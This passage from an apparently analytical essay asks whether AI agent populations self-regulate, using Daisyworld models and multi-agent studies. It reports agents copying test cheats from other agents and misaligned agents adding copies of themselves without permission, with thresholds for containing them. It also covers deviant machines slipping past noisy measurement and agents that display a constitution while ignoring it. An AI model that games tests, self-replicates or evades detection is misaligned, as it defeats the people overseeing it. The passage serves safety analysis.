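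In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues let pairs of agents meet briefly after giving one agent in each pair a message designed to spread. When the other agent's instructions included a paragraph warning about such messages, it resisted completely, and in many cases it persuaded the carrier to rewrite its own instructions. Even without such a paragraph, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the message from their own files and warned their partners. One agent's correction did change another's conduct in these experiments, but the correction came from the designer's warning in the first case and the model's training in the second. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that well-trained agents can protect one another than that order can arise without design.

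Results also differ on whether a population recovers once a bad influence has gone. Magistrali (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had agents sort security alerts alongside a minority that always argued for the same decision. Once the minority left, average behaviour moved back towards its original level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), by contrast, groups could stay in a bad state after the manipulation ended because each agent tended to follow the apparent majority. The recovery Magistrali found need not be regulation, since agents that simply return to their trained habits would recover in the same way.

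### Would a variety of models weaken copying?

If every agent runs on the same model, a situation that leads one to misbehave will probably lead the others to do the same. Mixing models could help if some of them refuse to copy misconduct, or if agents copy it less readily from a model unlike their own.

Some models refuse to copy misconduct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Suppose that each cheat reaches six agents and a susceptible model copies it 40 per cent of the time, so m is 2.4. Giving half the agents a model that never copies lowers m to 1.2, and m drops below 1 once that share exceeds 58 per cent. A population made up entirely of the resistant model would do better still, so the benefit comes from resistance rather than variety. Variety is useful mainly as insurance when nobody knows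 which model will resist.

The evidence that agents copy less from unfamiliar models is weak. Hu and colleagues trained two small open models to cheat and showed their programs to other models. The table gives the share of an agent's programs that used the cheat after it had seen five examples from one of the cheating models, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Model that saw the examples | Share that used the cheat |
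|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, without the training to cheat | 0.0% |

Ordinary copies of the small model did not pick up the cheat at all, while two much stronger models used it nearly three quarters of the time. A population running only on the small model would have contained this cheat better than a mixed one. The small model may have been unable to carry out the cheat, so its low rate doesn't show that it had better values. Models can also become more likely to cheat after a failed attempt. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first attempt, but with three examples in view, it cheated in 14.5 per cent of the cases where it retried after that attempt failed.

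Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that an idea would be less likely to survive intact in a more varied population, but they did not test this. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) reports a related effect in groups of ten agents choosing a common label. In one mixed group, the two agents running on the model Yi settled on one label and the other eight on another, although all-Yi groups usually agreed. Differences between models can therefore block the spread of a convention, but misconduct may spread differently, because a shortcut can help an agent pass a test and a label does not. In Emergence World's mixed town, some agents behaved better than they did among copies of their own model, and others behaved worse.

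Vaid's networks all used one model, so the most direct test, a network of several models with a single planted cheater, has yet to be run. Choosing models from different companies might not make such a network very varied. In the trading simulations reported in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), misconduct rates had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points among models from the same company, but only about 2 between the companies' averages. The comparison covers only three to five models per company. If the pattern holds more widely, an agent's behavior will be hard to predict from its model's developer, and operators who want a varied network will have to test each model.

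## Thresholds beyond which regulation fails

Agents that correct one another's misconduct may stop doing so beyond some threshold. The fourth premise, survival of the transition, requires a population to stay within its limits while it grows and conditions change. Even a population that regulates itself well can fail if it is pushed too hard, conditions change too fast, or it starts from the wrong state. Daisyworld, for example, shows hysteresis, because daisies that have died out under a bright star don't return when the star dims slightly. Several simulated towns of AI agents also died out, but those experiments did not vary the pressure on the towns, so they can't show where a threshold lies.

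### Deserts that spread

The original Daisyworld has no geography. In later versions the surface is a grid in which each cell is bare or holds one daisy. Heat flows between neighbouring cells, daisies can seed only the cells beside them, and seedlings may be slightly darker or paler than their parents. Because every shade is available, the daisies can match their colour to the star's brightness almost exactly. They keep the planet very close to 22.5°C over a wide range of brightness, so the approaching limit cannot be seen in the temperature. Regulation ends abruptly at a brightness of about 1.8 or 2.3, depending on the rule for when a seed takes root. Life does not recover until the brightness has fallen to about 1.25.

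In 2003 Ackland and colleagues described how the collapse unfolds on a curved planet, where the equator receives the most light. Round patches of desert form at the equator and close up again. Bare ground absorbs more light than the pale daisies around it, so each desert is a hot spot that loses heat across its edge. Doubling a desert's width doubles its edge but quadruples its area, so the middle of a large desert is harder to cool. Eventually one patch passes a critical size and spreads all the way around the planet. A little cooling prevents this while the deserts are still forming and closing, but reversing it afterwards takes much more cooling.

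In *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld*, Ackland raised the brightness of the sunlight on a flat grid planet in steps of 0.1, starting from 1.0. After each of the first six steps, the daisies restored the balance between incoming and outgoing energy within 10,000 units of time, or about 200 daisy lifetimes. The step to 1.7 killed enough daisies to create deserts, which at first made the planet absorb even more energy. Paler daisies then evolved in the surviving areas and reclaimed the bare ground over 20,000 units. Recovery from the next step took 50,000. At 1.9, deserts and daisies were still drifting around the planet after 120,000 units.

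The six shocks that the daisies absorbed easily were therefore a poor guide to the seventh, which was the same size. Something similar could happen in an online market. If fraud had driven honest traders out of a small section, they might move back in, because they could still do most of their business in neighboring sections. But in a large enough section, an honest trader in the middle would meet only fraudsters and leave.

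### A habitat in pieces

Werner von Bloh and colleagues modelled the effects of people clearing land by making randomly chosen cells on a grid planet permanently infertile. Regulation barely suffered until about 41 per cent of the cells were infertile, because heat from each barren patch flowed into the vegetation beside it. Around that point, which physicists call the percolation threshold, the barren cells joined up and divided the vegetation into islands. Beyond it, regulation progressively broke down.

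Heat still crosses the gaps between islands but daisies do not, so an island that lacks a suitable colour can't receive it from elsewhere, and poorly suited daisies persist there. Breaking up the habitat increased the variety of daisies on the planet but weakened regulation. This qualifies the earlier finding that diversity helps, because the useful types must also be able to reach the places that lack them. The pattern of clearing also matters. When the fertile land consisted of separate squares that gradually shrank, regulation suffered from the start.

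The figure of 41 per cent applies to a grid on which each cell has four neighbours. In a large network where each member has six links to others chosen at random, about 80 per cent of the members could drop out before the rest broke up into small groups. Even if a population of AI agents had such a threshold, crossing it could be good or bad, because links between agents carry both warnings and the shortcuts that agents copy. Operators who isolate their agents from one another stop both.

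### Change that outruns the response

The daisies on these planets had time to respond, because the star brightened slowly or in widely spaced steps. Weaver and Dyke, in *The importance of timescales for the emergence of environmental self-regulation*, examined what happens when it brightens quickly. They simplified the original model so that daisies cover the whole planet and only the mix of colours changes. Let a* be the share that white daisies would eventually cover if the star stayed as it is, and a the share they cover now. Then

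da/dt = (a* − a) / τ

where τ is the average lifetime of a daisy. If a* rises at a steady rate v, the actual share ends up rising at the same rate but trails behind by vτ.

With the original death rate of 0.3, τ is about 3.3. If the required share of white cover rises by 0.01 per unit of time, the actual share trails it by 0.033. In the 1983 equations at a luminosity of 1, replacing that much white cover with black warms the planet by about 2.6 degrees. If the required share rises ten times faster, the lag is 0.33 and the planet is 23 degrees too warm. Even the white patches are then at about 39°C, where daisies die much faster than they grow.

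Weaver and Dyke found a sharp threshold in the ratio of daisy lifetime to the time over which the star brightens. The daisies regulate the planet when the ratio is below this threshold, but die out before regulating it to any significant extent when the ratio is above it. The threshold falls towards zero near the limits of regulation, because white daisies then cover almost the whole planet and have little room to spread. A population close to its limit can therefore survive only very slow change.

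A faster response can slow recovery from a shock. After a sudden change in temperature, daisies overshoot if they turn over quickly compared with the time the planet takes to warm or cool, because they are still reacting to heat that the planet is already losing. At a luminosity of 1, oscillations begin when the daisies' lifetime is less than twice the planet's heating time. The disturbance then takes up to twice as long to fade as it would with very slow daisies. AI agents could overshoot in the same way if they adjusted their requests every second using a congestion measurement that was a minute old.

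Pressure that quickly reverses is also easier to survive than pressure that keeps building. In the model ecosystems of *Periodic Environmental Forcing Shapes the Stability of Complex Ecological Networks* (2026), communities were stable under a wider range of conditions when the environment oscillated faster. A network of AI agents that copes with a daily rush may still fail with ten times as many agents next year.

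### When numbers alone change the outcome

In the Daisyworld examples, regulation fails when something outside the population changes. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes a threshold in the size of the population itself. It models misaligned agents (agents that pursue goals people do not want) that can add members to their population without permission. The population loses members when, for example, an operator shuts an agent down or an agent's computing budget runs out.

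Let N be the number of agents and p the chance that an attempt to add members succeeds. A success adds κ new members, on average, for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the members disappears during the time an attempt takes. Measured in units of that time, the population changes at the rate

dN/dt = N[κp − μ]

If the agents work independently, p is the same for a group of ten as for a group of a million, so the population has no critical size. It grows if p exceeds μ/κ and shrinks if it doesn't, and testing single agents would be enough to show which will happen.

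If the agents collaborate on one attempt, p can rise with N. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps, which members can divide among themselves. They assume that each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion. Suppose that a single agent succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and that

p(N) = 1 − 0.9N^(−0.05)

so that each doubling reduces the chance of failure by about 3.4 per cent. Suppose also that μ/κ is 0.2. The population then holds steady when 0.9N^(−0.05) equals 0.8, which gives

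N = (0.9/0.8)^20 ≈ 10.5

A group of 10 agents shrinks while a group of 11 grows, even though the agents are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone.

Below the threshold, losses end any small outbreak of rogue agents, which is the containment Millidge hopes for. Above it, each new rogue agent makes further growth easier, which is positive feedback. Crowding makes further growth harder for daisies because each one leaves less ground for the rest, although white daisies under a bright star also help one another by cooling the planet.

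The equation tracks only averages, so the threshold of 10.5 is the size at which the average outcome changes from decline to growth. Chance can still move a small group across it in either direction. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, a successful attempt multiplies the group's size by 1.8 and a failed one multiplies it by 0.8. A group of 6 has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding on its next attempt, which would take it above the threshold. A group of 20 has a 48 per cent chance of failing three times in a row, which would take it below.

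### What scarcity changes

In the basic model, κ is constant, so a population that passes the threshold grows forever. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that this ignores scarcity, and that κ should depend on N if resources run short. A simple way to add scarcity is to replace κ with κ(1 − N/1000), so that growth stops at 1,000 members. The table shows how many members the example population gains, on average, for each one it loses.

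| Members | Gained per loss, constant κ | Gained per loss, with scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| 399 | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.81 | 0 |

Scarcity raises the lower threshold only slightly, from 10.5 to 11.2, but it also creates a stable population size of about 399. Populations above that size shrink towards it, and those between the threshold and that size grow towards it. By the definition used for Daisyworld, this population regulates its own size.

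The resting point limits the number of misaligned agents but does not make them less harmful, and it makes them harder to remove. If people shut down 90 per cent of the 399 agents, the population would tend to grow back from the remaining 40. A single purge would have to remove more than 97 per cent to bring the population below the threshold. A lasting increase in the rate of losses works much better. With these numbers, κp/μ is below 1 at every population size once μ/κ exceeds about 0.257, so detecting and shutting down agents about 30 per cent faster would eventually eliminate them.

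Coordination problems can also limit growth. In one variant, Crawley and Tanaka assume that members of a large group get in one another's way, so that useful work peaks at 1,500 members and then declines. With the other settings they chose, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 members. There is no upper limit if the agents can avoid this congestion, for instance by splitting into separate groups or leaving some members idle.

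### Populations that settle, divide or cycle

When a population can settle at either zero or 399, its starting size largely determines which it reaches. *Agentic Hives* (Garnier, 2026) uses economic growth theory to study more generally when agent populations behave this way. The model sorts agents into families with different jobs, such as reasoning and checking. A central program divides computing power and memory among the families to produce the greatest total benefit. A family grows while an extra agent adds more value than it uses up, and shrinks when it adds less.

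The outcome depends on whether each extra agent in a family adds less than the one before (diminishing returns) and on how much the size of one family helps or hinders another (spillovers).

| Conditions | Possible outcome |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns in every family and weak spillovers | One stable mix of families |
| Families that help each other, with at least one whose returns do not diminish | Several stable mixes, with history deciding between them |
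| One family helps another that hinders it, and the spillover passes a critical strength | Repeating cycles |
| Increasing returns and strong spillovers | No stable mix unless an operator caps the numbers |

With only two families, cycles also require that at least one family gain from its own growth. Otherwise, the swings die away.

These conditions are plausible, but Garnier's simulations do not confirm them. They all measure benefit by the logarithm of output. With that choice, the spillovers cancel out of the growth equation, leaving

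dN/dt = wη − cN

where w is the weight given to a family's output, η describes its returns and c is the cost of an agent. Each family then settles at wη/c whatever the others do, so there can be no cycles and no second resting point. In the main example with three families, the equation gives populations of about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.18, while the paper reports 4.2, 5.1 and 3.7. The several stable mixes and the cycle that it also reports can't come from the equations as written.

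The central program also makes this designed regulation, whatever the simulations show. Increasing returns are the part relevant to undesigned populations, and they also produce the threshold in Crawley and Tanaka's model. When agents become more productive as their number grows, regulation at one population size is weak evidence of regulation at another.

### Measuring the distance to a threshold

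Some systems show statistical signs as they approach collapse. As the feedback that restores a system weakens, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and each measurement becomes more like the one before. Weaver and Dyke (2015), in *Early warning signals in complex ecosystems*, tested these last two signs in a model with many randomly chosen species and two environmental variables. Both strengthened as a slowly rising pressure brought the system towards a sudden change. Lopsided fluctuations, another proposed warning, gave no consistent signal.

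The warnings did not show how large the coming change would be or whether it would be reversible. Recovery also slowed in one case where the system then changed smoothly and reversibly, so the warning would have been a false alarm. The method works only if the system responds quickly compared with how fast the pressure on it changes, and if measurements are frequent enough to catch each recovery.

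Researchers could measure recovery directly in AI agents by applying a small disturbance to a contained population, such as a brief cut in a shared resource, and recording how long the agents take to restore it. They could repeat the test as they add agents or increase the lasting pressure. In Ackland's simulation, the planet took 20,000 time units to recover from one step and 50,000 from a later one, before a further step from which it did not fully recover. Researchers could also compare how fast conditions change with how fast operators replace or retrain their agents, and remove agents or links at random to find out when correction stops spreading.

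Estimating a threshold for growth requires measuring how success rises with group size and how quickly people detect and remove agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend measuring both while gradually increasing the size of populations in controlled environments, and repeating the estimate for every new generation of models. They cite a study by Zhan and colleagues in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024, and they fit their own curve to OpenAI's tests of 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks. None of these tasks involves adding members to a population. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on security-related tasks stop at 16 agents, although it has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

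The exponent in p(N), which is 0.05 in the example above, measures how much a group gains from collaboration. On a benchmark of software security tasks, the fitted exponent ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 for a single model, depending on how much reasoning its agents did. The next table gives the threshold across that range, assuming a lone agent succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

| μ/κ | Exponent 0.025 | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.069 |
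|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 111 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 1,470 | 38 | 14 |
| 0.30 | 23,200 | 152 | 38 |

Modest errors in the measurements can thus change the estimated threshold a thousandfold. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka compare several versions of their model that all give a 10 per cent chance of success at 16 agents. The threshold is about 463 agents if useful work rises in proportion to the group, 550 if it levels off, 761 if congestion eventually reduces it, and 1,714 if it rises less than proportionally throughout. A test that stopped at 16 agents could not reliably distinguish these versions.

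The model is therefore a reason to test larger groups and a guide to what to record, but its numbers can't serve as safe limits. Crawley and Tanaka make a similar point, and say they have not established whether any current population is near a threshold.

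## Whether a self-regulating AI population would serve people

The fifth premise, fit with human needs, requires that an AI population maintain a state that people want. Self-regulation alone doesn't ensure this. Daisyworld holds the temperature that suits daisies, and an inhabitant who preferred 15°C could do little about it. Even dimming the star a little would make the planet slightly warmer, because black daisies would spread.

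A population can defend only what affects how its members survive or spread. Agents that need electricity have reason to protect the power grid, and agents that need paying customers have reason to keep them satisfied, or at least seem to. Neither kind has reason to protect clean air or fair elections unless these affect the electricity or customers it needs. Whether the population serves people therefore depends on how much the agents need them, and on whether agents that don't spend effort on people outcompete those that do.

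### Does competition favour AIs that ignore people?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because they differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread more than others. Selection then favours whatever behaviour helps a version spread. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish when it comes at the expense of others, even if the agent intends no harm.

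He compares an agent told not to break the law with one told only not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will generally do better, and companies that want results will copy it. Agents that are hard to switch off, or that merely appear useful, may spread for the same reason.

Hendrycks also examines the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer the other. Kin selection favours relatives, and an AI's relatives are other AIs. Group selection favours groups that work well, and a group of advanced AIs might work better without people in it. These mechanisms could make AIs cooperate closely with one another while leaving people out. So if AI agents keep order among themselves, that is only weak evidence that they would look after people.

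One of his remedies has a similar weakness. He suggests that cooperating AIs band together against any agent that tries to dominate the rest, and calls the result a self-regulating ecosystem. Such a coalition could collude against people, so he thinks it would need imposed ties to people. But the AIs would work more efficiently without those ties, so selection would favor AIs without them too.

The word "selfish" can mislead here, because a trait that helps its carrier spread can still involve real concern for someone else. If breeders choose devoted guide dogs, a dog's devotion to its owner is selfish in the evolutionary sense, but the dog still cares about its owner.

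Boudry and Friederich's main objection in *The Selfish Machine?* is based on domestication. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by controlling which ones reproduce. AI developers likewise decide which systems to build, release and withdraw, so competition among AIs can favour docility. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs that "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision, could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks describes. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) returns to the argument and points to a newer paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry.

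Competition between companies does not necessarily make products more dangerous either. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer over the decades under commercial pressure, because customers cared about safety and regulators set standards. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. They also note that domestication does not guarantee safety, since breeders have produced fighting dogs.

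This objection defeats the claim that selfish AIs are the default outcome, but it doesn't cover cases where the people who select an agent are not the people it affects. Airline passengers have good reason to choose a safe plane because they will be on it. A firm that buys a negotiating agent wants it to win, and the other side suffers if the agent wins by deceit. Domestication would then help buyers in ways that harm everyone else.

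### A market that cannot see exactly what it buys

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a case between domestication and ferality. Firms choose which machines to run and how much electricity each one gets, so people can always unplug them. But nobody can rewrite a machine's software, and each machine copies that software onto any new machine it builds.

Each machine's software sets a number h, and the machine uses its first h units of output to make copies of itself and the rest to make goods for people. An efficient machine has an h of 1, which keeps the number of machines steady and leaves as much as possible for people. If a copying error produces a machine with an h of 1.01 and nothing limits its descendants, their number grows by 1 per cent a generation.

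When buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, prices can limit the spread of machines that mistakenly make more than one copy. These machines become worthless, so a firm that owns one loses money by running it long enough to make the extra copies. The firm therefore gives the machine less electricity, and the machine's line does not spread.

When buyers see only a noisy measurement of how many copies a machine made, containment fails. Suppose that the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies will look too productive of copies only 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if buyers destroy all the copies whenever this happens, its line grows by a factor of at least

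1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005

per generation. A smaller deviation brings a smaller advantage, but the chance of detection shrinks much faster. Ely and Szentes prove that some small deviation always gets through, however accurate the measurement, as long as it is not perfect.

The only stable outcome in their model is an economy in which machines make only machines. If a machine appears that makes 0.9 copies of itself and a few goods for people, its line shrinks by a tenth each generation until it disappears. The economy then returns to its previous state, in which people get nothing.

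The proof does not cover how quickly deviants spread, which matters in practice. In the example above, the most successful kind of deviant doubles its numbers relative to efficient machines in about 140 generations. If buyers measured ten times more accurately, doubling would take about 14,000 generations. With a new generation every day, that would be 38 years instead of five months, and people might use the extra time to change the software.

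The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the largest errors are vanishingly rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with an h of 1.01 would look abnormal 5 per cent of the time. Destroying its copies whenever that happened would shrink its line by about 4 per cent a generation. A test with a sharp cut-off could therefore stop small deviations that a more gradual test lets through.

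### Farms that share their beer

In that model people stay in charge but fail to notice what is happening. In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang (2026) instead assumes that people write the agents' first principles and then have no further control. He asks whether the agents could hold one another to serving people.

His agents play a farming game. Half of them grow barley and half grow hops, and making beer takes both. Each round has three steps:

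1. Every farm plants a crop.
2. The game pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. Each reads the other's principles and decides whether to trade. They get beer only if both agree.
3. Each farm sends a share s of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion.

Some farms then die. New farms go to existing owners in proportion to the beer they invested, and each new farm inherits its owner's principles.

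People give the farms nothing in return for beer, so sharing it with them slows the growth of both the farm that shares and the whole group. This makes the problem harder than in many models of human cooperation, where punishing cheats strengthens the whole group and helps it outlast its rivals. But farms do need one another, because a farm that nobody trades with has no beer to invest. Chassang looks for principles that use this dependence among agents to protect people, on whom the agents don't depend.

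Plain altruists, which share half their beer and trade with anyone, quickly lose out to selfish farms. A selfish mutant trades just as often but invests all its beer, so its line grows twice as fast. If 1 per cent of farms start out selfish, they match the altruists in number after just under seven generations.

A first-order enforcer shares half its beer and refuses to trade with anyone who doesn't share. This stops selfish mutants directly, but not mutants that share and trade with anyone. Every enforcer still accepts these mutants, so they lose nothing by dropping the rule and can also trade with any selfish farms that appear. As the sharing mutants accumulate, selfish farms find more partners. Like the cheats of Daisyworld, these mutants benefit from enforcement without taking part in it.

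Adding a second rule, to refuse anyone who lacks the first, doesn't solve the problem. Nobody checks for the second rule, so farms can drop it without penalty, which leaves the first rule unprotected. Chassang proves that any finite chain of such rules can fail this way, starting with the last rule added. A wholly selfish population, by contrast, resists every rare mutant.

### A norm that enforces itself

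The chain needs a last rule that protects both the other rules and itself. Under this rule, a norm enforcer trades only with partners that hold all the same rules, including this one. A farm that weakens any of them loses its trade with the whole population.

Suppose norm enforcers share half their beer and a fraction u of the population is selfish. A norm enforcer finds an acceptable partner with probability 1 − u and invests half its beer, so its expected investment is 0.5(1 − u). Selfish farms can trade only with one another, so their expected investment is u. The norm enforcers grow faster when u is below one third.

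That protects well against a rare mutant but much less well against a steady supply of them. Norm enforcers keep growing only if they make up two thirds of the population, while selfish farms need only one third. If random changes keep moving the population back and forth, it will shift toward selfishness more easily than it will shift back.

Chassang works out the long-run result for a population of N farms in which one farm at a time dies and mutations are rare. With ten farms that share half their beer, a lone selfish farm is 4.5 times as likely to disappear as to gain a second farm. But a lone norm enforcer among nine selfish farms is 18 times as likely to disappear as to gain one. The chance that a single mutant eventually takes over the whole population is

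(2 − s)^−(N−1) = 1.5^−9, or about 1 in 38, for a selfish mutant

((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1) = (1/3)^9, or about 1 in 19,700, for a norm enforcer.

The population therefore spends nearly all its time in the selfish state. The long-run share of norm enforcers is

(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

which comes to 0.5⁹/(1 + 0.5⁹), or 1/513, about 0.2 per cent. The same formula gives the other entries in this table.

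| Share of beer sent to people | Enforcers in the long run, 10 farms | Enforcers in the long run, 100 farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 27% |
| 10% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.2% | Effectively none |

A norm that requires little sacrifice from its followers lasts far better than a generous one. A larger population also makes the norm less likely to survive here, although size protected the evolving populations on the simulated beaches. Luck can occasionally restore the norm in a small population, but the selfish side's advantage almost always decides the outcome in a large one.

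The formula doesn't give how long the decline takes. In a population of 100 norm enforcers sharing half their beer, a single selfish mutant would take over about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ attempts. If mutants appeared only one at a time, the norm could last longer than matters in practice. The norm fails quickly only if many farms change at once, or if changes tend to go in one direction.

### A hundred farms over a hundred rounds

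Both happened when Chassang ran the game with real language model agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made every decision. Each farm had a written constitution of up to ten principles, which was also its only memory between rounds. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced per round. Chassang ran each set of starting principles ten times.

All the farms in a run started with the same constitution. The altruists' constitution required them to return at least half their beer to people and to avoid rotten seeds. Enforcers also had a rule to reject partners who did not commit to returning at least 40 per cent. Norm enforcers had a further rule to reject partners who weren't selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one".

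After every round, each farm had a one-in-four chance that the model would rewrite one of its ten slots from scratch. Every farm then revised its whole constitution based on its latest results, under instructions to keep its existing principles and add useful discoveries, such as which seeds yielded the most.

The last row of this table describes a fourth type, pragmatic enforcers. Alignment is the share of all beer that went to people.

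| Starting constitution | Alignment | Beer sent to people | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Enforcement slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the last 20 rounds, alignment averaged only about 6 per cent across the first three types. Norm enforcers kept alignment higher overall than ordinary enforcers did, but people received almost the same amount of beer from both. This was because norm enforcers refused so many trades that they produced less. Measuring only the alignment percentage would therefore have overestimated the benefit to people.

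Few farms became purely selfish. Instead, their commitments to people weakened, became conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds and growth. Chassang compares this to companies whose stated duties to the public fade under commercial pressure. There are more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it exactly, so mutations weakened principles more often than they restored them. Chassang's formula leaves this out because it treats the two as equally likely.

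Farms were still rejecting many trades at the end of the runs, when little beer was going to people. Their selectivity no longer served the purpose for which the designer introduced it. This is worrying for the fifth premise, because an observer who saw agents still refusing to trade with one another might think they were still protecting people.

### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Ordinary norm enforcers do worst when there are few of them, because they give away half their beer and refuse most potential partners. A population that has lost the norm can therefore rarely regain it. To address this, Chassang designed pragmatic enforcers, which apply the norm only when there are many of them.

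In the mathematical version, pragmatic enforcers behave exactly like selfish farms while they make up less than half of the population. Above half, they trade only with one another. If they share half their beer when fully committed, they must wait to start sharing until they make up at least two thirds of the population. At two thirds, they find a partner twice as often as selfish farms do, which makes up for investing half as much. They grow at least as fast as selfish farms at every population size, and in the long run the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time.

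This resilience has a drawback for people, who get nothing while the pragmatic enforcers are in the minority. That might be tolerable if the product is beer, but not if it is food or medicine.

The constitution in the simulation was less strict. Under it, farms were supposed to return at least half their beer when the partner was committed to sharing and 30 per cent otherwise. Each farm learned what share of beer people had received in the previous round. If the share was above 40 per cent, the farm applied all its trading rules, and if it was below, the farm required only that a partner return something.

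Pragmatic enforcers sent about a quarter more beer to people than either other kind of enforcer. Their alignment fell over time but always stayed above the others'. The ranking was the same on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, where ten runs per constitution gave alignment of 17, 25, 27 and 34 per cent, in the order of the table. Pragmatic enforcers also came first in single runs on GPT-5-mini. The rest of the order depended on the method of rewriting, and ordinary enforcers did better than norm enforcers in one variant.

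All of this requires agents to be able to read one another's principles. A farm that displayed the right constitution but ignored it when dividing its beer would keep its trading partners and grow faster than they did. Chassang acknowledges this difficulty. Anthropic, for example, publishes much about the constitution it gives its Claude models, but an outsider can't easily check that an agent applies it to every decision, and a full check might expose business secrets. Agents could instead judge one another by past conduct, but that would bring back the problem of noisy measurement that Ely and Szentes describe.

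Refusing to trade works as a sanction only while agents need one another. If a few large systems could carry out production from start to finish, they could ignore a boycott. Chassang accepts that his approach cannot succeed in that case.

His agents didn't invent these norms either. He wrote both the duty to share and the rules for policing it, so this tests whether designed regulation keeps working after its designers have left. His other suggestions also rely on people. Drawing on research into antibiotic resistance, he argues that agents can learn from weak safeguards how to evade stronger ones, and that developers should hold some capable models in reserve for monitoring. He also wants developers to train agents to recognise and report misconduct by others.

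### A market with a fixed reward

In the farming game, selection works against people because beer that goes to them can't help a farm grow. *Economy of Minds* describes a system with the opposite arrangement, in which an agent can stay in business only if the system completes tasks that people set.

Each agent has two written prompts, one describing when it should act and the other what it should do, as well as a fixed bid and a store of virtual money. At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions apply enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system if it is the first to act. Any reward for the task goes to the agent whose action earned it.

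Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 5, and the finished task earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3 from the executor, for a profit of 1. The executor pays 3 and receives 5 from the verifier, for a profit of 2. The verifier pays 5 and receives the 10, for a profit of 5. If the work is bad and earns nothing, only the verifier loses money at first. But verifiers that keep buying bad work go bankrupt, and the executor then has nobody to sell bad work to, so the payments carry information about the final result back to agents that never see it.

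Every agent pays rent between tasks. The system replaces agents whose money falls below zero with modified versions, and it also makes slightly altered copies of the richest agents. It sets a newcomer's bid just above those of its competitors, which guarantees the newcomer at least one chance to act.

The table gives average results where available. For the last two tasks, lower figures are better.

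| Task | Economy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct answers | 43.9% | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research, correct answers | 52.5% | 45.0% for one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research, correct answers | 8.5% | 1.8% for a rival group of evolving agents |
| Chip design, energy use multiplied by delay | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
| Moving data between computers, cost | 673 | 930 for a rival evolutionary system |

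In the best-known result, a group of limited agents, all running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in mathematics in its best run, overtaking a single agent on the same model. The average run reached 43.9 per cent, which was a large improvement but still below the single agent. The gains on the other tasks are more convincing.

In financial research, selection contributed more to the market's accuracy than the auctions did. Average accuracy fell from 52.5 to 48.0 per cent without auctions, to 33.5 without copies of successful agents, and to 26.0 without replacements based on failed agents. When the team added a generalist with access to every tool, it did not take over, and the number of specialists continued to grow.

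The division of labour emerged from the agents' interactions, since nobody assigned them to each step or planned how they would work together. But the goal came from the designers, who chose the tasks, decided what counted as success, and set the rent and the auction rules. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) notes that people still design the rules of this economy, which has so far contained only 10 to 17 agents.

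### Who pays the agents

The farming game and *Economy of Minds* both use selection and trade, but they differ in where agents get the resources to persist. A small change to the farming game shows how much this matters. Suppose that people return r units of resources to a farm for each unit of beer it sends them. A farm that shares a fraction s can then invest

1 − s + rs = 1 − s(1 − r)

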